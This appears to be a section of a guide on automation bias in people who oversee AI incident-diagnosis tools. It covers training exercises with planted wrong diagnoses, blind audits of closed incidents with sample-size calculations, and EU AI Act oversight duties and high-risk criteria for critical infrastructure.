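People check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people in a process-control simulation. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice significantly more thoroughly, though some risk remained. The control-room experiment with 88 students had a similar result. A failure probably has this effect only if the trainee finds out that the diagnosis was wrong. The students did, but the people checking emissions figures apparently did not.

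A company can build an exercise from a closed incident whose cause it has confirmed. The trainer writes a wrong diagnosis that is plausible and cites real evidence, as the memory-leak explanation of the webhook fault did. The trainer then mixes it with correct diagnoses of other incidents. Trainees say what they would do and which check they would make first, and then learn the true cause. The trainer should count rejected correct diagnoses as well as accepted wrong ones, because otherwise trainees could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Planted errors should be used only in exercises because they could prolong a live incident. Nobody has established how long the benefit lasts in on-call teams, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise.

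### Auditing closed incidents

Exercises show how people respond to errors that a trainer chose. To learn about the tool's actual errors, a company can audit incidents it has already closed:

1. Draw incidents at random, including those that nobody complained about.
2. Give an expert the original alert, the saved telemetry and the history of changes and repairs. Remove the AI's answer and everything based on it, which often includes the root cause in the postmortem.
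3. Have the expert name the cause, with "cannot tell" as an acceptable answer. A second expert should repeat some of the cases to show how often experts disagree.
4. Have someone else compare the expert's cause with the AI's, using marking rules written in advance.
5. For each wrong diagnosis, find out whether anyone caught it before acting on it, and how long that took.

The expert has to work without seeing the AI's answer, which could influence their own. Google collects some of its verified data less strictly. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, a program suggests which repairs the engineer made, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestions. This saves a lot of work, and engineers usually know what they did. The method would be riskier for collecting causes than repairs, because an engineer who never learned the true cause could simply accept the AI's.

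The audit produces three measures: the tool's error rate, the share of wrong diagnoses that people caught before acting, and the time they took to catch them. The number of incidents needed to estimate a rate is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected rate and m is the acceptable margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level. The next table assumes that 26% of diagnoses are wrong, as in the earlier example of a company with 40 incidents a month, and that people catch half of the wrong ones.

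| What the company wants to know | Incidents to audit |
|---|---|
| Error rate, within 10 percentage points | 74 |
| Error rate, within 5 points | 296 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses caught, within 10 points | About 370 |
| Whether the error rate has fallen from 26% to 16% | About 260 before and 260 after |

The third row is so large because only wrong diagnoses count towards it, and the company has to audit about 370 incidents, more than nine months' worth, to find 96 wrong ones. Among the 74 incidents in the first row, about 19 diagnoses would be wrong, so the estimated share caught could be off by 22 percentage points either way. The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

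A company can learn more from the same 74 audits by choosing half from familiar incidents and half from new kinds. To estimate the overall error rate, it multiplies the familiar error rate by 0.8 and the new one by 0.2, their shares of all incidents, and adds the results. This estimate is about as precise as before, but the margin of error for new kinds of incident shrinks from about 23 percentage points to 15, because the audit includes 37 of them instead of about 15. At eight a month, collecting those 37 takes nearly five months, so the company has to keep the telemetry at least that long.

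The average time to catch an error can mislead, because it covers only the errors that someone caught. If people stop noticing the difficult ones, the average may improve. The company should report the number of uncaught errors alongside the average. The measured error rates can then replace the invented 25% in the rule for acting. If an agent's record on one kind of incident gets worse, the company can withdraw its permission to act on that kind.

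### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates how people oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Its *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also quote an earlier opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience, much as Bainbridge had argued.

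Most tools that diagnose IT incidents are probably not high-risk. The most relevant high-risk category is critical infrastructure, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions for it from the Commission's draft guidelines. The tool must be a safety component, and it must serve critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The authorities must also have designated the organisation using it a "critical entity".

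The first condition excludes most diagnostic tools. The European Commission lists AI for managing trouble tickets among systems without a direct safety function, while AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre has one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or service efficiency, but a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

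The boundary is less clear for electricity grids. In the draft guidelines, AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that warns a control centre of an impending outage is not. The Commission reasons that the second system only gives the operator more options, and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But an operator who believes a false warning might switch the wrong load. The Commission treats the operator as a safeguard, which automation bias can weaken. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

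The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. The amended Act also requires providers and organisations that use AI, including ordinary diagnostic tools, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

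### Guidance for industrial control systems

A wrong diagnosis can do physical damage in operational technology, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where the benefits justify them, establish clear governance, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

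### Why a warning is not enough

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as requiring them only to tell overseers that automation bias exists. Such warnings have often failed. In the simulated control room, 43% of students followed the first wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid was imperfect.

Workload, fatigue and job design also cause automation bias. The organisation that uses the system mostly controls these, while Article 14 addresses the provider. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty plausibly extends to it. They want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on the bias, and they read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce it. They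 also warn that a provider that fears liability might design its system so that people reject too many correct outputs.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval does not prove bias, because the overseer may have had good reasons for it at the time. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, including when people made their decisions. Blind audits would give those experts better evidence than an engineer's signed statement that they had read a warning, because the audits measure how many wrong diagnoses people catch.
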